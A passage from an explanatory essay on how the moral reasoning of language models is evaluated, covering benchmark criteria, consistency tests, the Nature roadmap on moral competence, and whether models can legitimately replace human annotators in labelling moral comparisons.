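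Zhu and Lazar object that many of the criteria were too demanding. They had GPT-5.4 look for criteria tied too closely to one way of arguing, and it rewrote 44% of them, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, but it is awkward to let models loosen the criteria for a test that other models take and another model grades. Neither version separates strong models from weak ones very well. The small Gemma 3 4B came within about three points of Claude Opus 4.6 on the original criteria and within about one on the new ones. No people took the test, so, as Zhu and Lazar point out, nobody knows whether a score of 60 is above or below human level.

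Writing criteria in advance also requires deciding what good advice is. Claude models did poorly on helpfulness in *MoReBench* partly because they often recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) likewise includes decisiveness among the five qualities it scores. But someone who thinks the reasons for and against telling the husband are evenly balanced might prefer a hesitant answer.

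### Changing the question

Another approach is to ask the same question in different ways and check whether the answer stays the same, which doesn't require anyone to judge how good the answer is. The largest example described here is a 2026 study by Kilov and colleagues. The researchers rejected the usual practice of having one model grade another, which they compared to "having the students mark each other's homework". They had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 short moral cases and then added material that shouldn't matter, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details, or a chat about something else. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions, and software measured how similar each model's two lists were in meaning. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar for all eight models.

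This finding is more encouraging than a result by Shaw and colleagues, which Zhu and Lazar cite, that emotional distractions can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%. The two findings can both be correct, because a sad story could change how a model weighs features without changing which ones it lists.

A stability test can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. A model that always overlooked the husband would produce perfectly matching lists. Kilov and colleagues address this by citing earlier evidence that models do well on plain cases. But that evidence includes the blind ratings from Aharoni's and Dillion's studies, so the method still depends partly on lay raters. Zhu and Lazar also warn that this kind of similarity measure is not sensitive to moral distinctions, so the software could miss changes that matter.

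Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities propose broader tests in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), they distinguish moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means producing them because of the considerations that are morally relevant. They recommend three kinds of test question:

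- New questions that a model can't have met in training. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.
- The same question in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words.
- Versions of a case that differ in one detail, which is sometimes relevant and sometimes not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but fine when planning a surprise party, and it is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday.

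Varying the relevant details makes the test much harder to pass by accident, because a model that always gave the same verdict would fail it, even though it would do well on a test of stability. In the affair case, a model should reconsider its verdict if it learns that the couple separated a year ago, but not if it learns the color of their front door.

The roadmap also says that moral norms vary between cultures and that a global effort to develop local tests may be necessary. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the roadmap's related point that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A good score may therefore reflect only the perspective that the test's wording happened to elicit.

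Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham who co-wrote the roadmap, doesn't think current models have moral competence, though he says future ones might. The roadmap argues that competence matters even to a developer who only needs correct labels, because it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. That seems right, but it applies to annotators too, and developers rarely ask why an annotator preferred one answer.

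### Facts that come out later

Much moral advice depends on predictions. Whether to give the friend two weeks depends partly on whether she is likely to confess, and the case for silence is weaker if the husband will probably find out anyway. Researchers could collect past dilemmas whose outcomes are now known, remove the endings, and ask models and annotators what would happen. They could then check the factual part of the advice against the outcomes, as the dermatologists' diagnoses were checked against biopsies. The outcomes would have to postdate the models' training, since a model might otherwise have seen them. This test could identify advisers who misunderstand how people behave, though it couldn't settle whether the husband had a right to know.

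Most of these tests did not include annotators, which is their main limitation for the question about labelling. *MoReBench* and the 2026 stability study tested only models. A more direct experiment would give a model and a group of typical crowdworkers the same pairs of moral answers, matched for style, and ask both to choose the better answer in each pair. Each pair would appear twice, the second time reordered and reworded. Researchers could then count how often the model and the crowdworkers contradicted themselves, and how often they chose the answer that met more of the experts' criteria. Those criteria would still be open to dispute, but the experiment would test the task that annotators perform.

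### Accuracy and legitimacy

If the model won that experiment, the result would be evidence of its accuracy. Schuster and Kilov argue that accuracy is only one of two good reasons to accept a moral judgment one disagrees with. The other is that the judgment came from a fair procedure, and either reason would be enough. Passengers defer to a pilot because she knows more about flying than they do. Voters whose candidate loses accept the result because the election was fair, even if they think most people chose badly.

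Fair procedure matters more when one system decides for many people. Human drivers react differently from one another in an unavoidable crash, so the danger to any pedestrian depends partly on luck. If every self-driving car protected its passengers at pedestrians' expense, pedestrians would bear that risk systematically. A model that labels millions of comparisons could have a similar effect, because it may favor the same side nearly every time. When human annotators disagree about loyalty, their labels preserve some of that disagreement.

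However, paid annotators have no public mandate either. Schuster and Kilov conclude that neither training on human feedback nor Constitutional AI gives people either kind of reason to accept a system's controversial outputs. Developers choose the annotators and write their instructions without a vote by the people affected. Replacing annotators with a model therefore loses less legitimacy than it might seem. A model that applied principles chosen through a fair public process could even have a better claim to legitimacy than hired annotators do.

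Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, is more concerned about people who take a model's advice. They usually can't see the ethical assumptions behind it, and letting the model decide for them may lead them to give up responsibility and lose practice in thinking critically. He argues that people need resistance to develop judgment, such as a good friend who questions their ideas. These are reasons to be cautious about consulting even an accurate model on one's own affairs. They apply less to labelling, because an annotator already judges on other people's behalf. However, a developer who believes a model's judgments are best may stop checking its labels.
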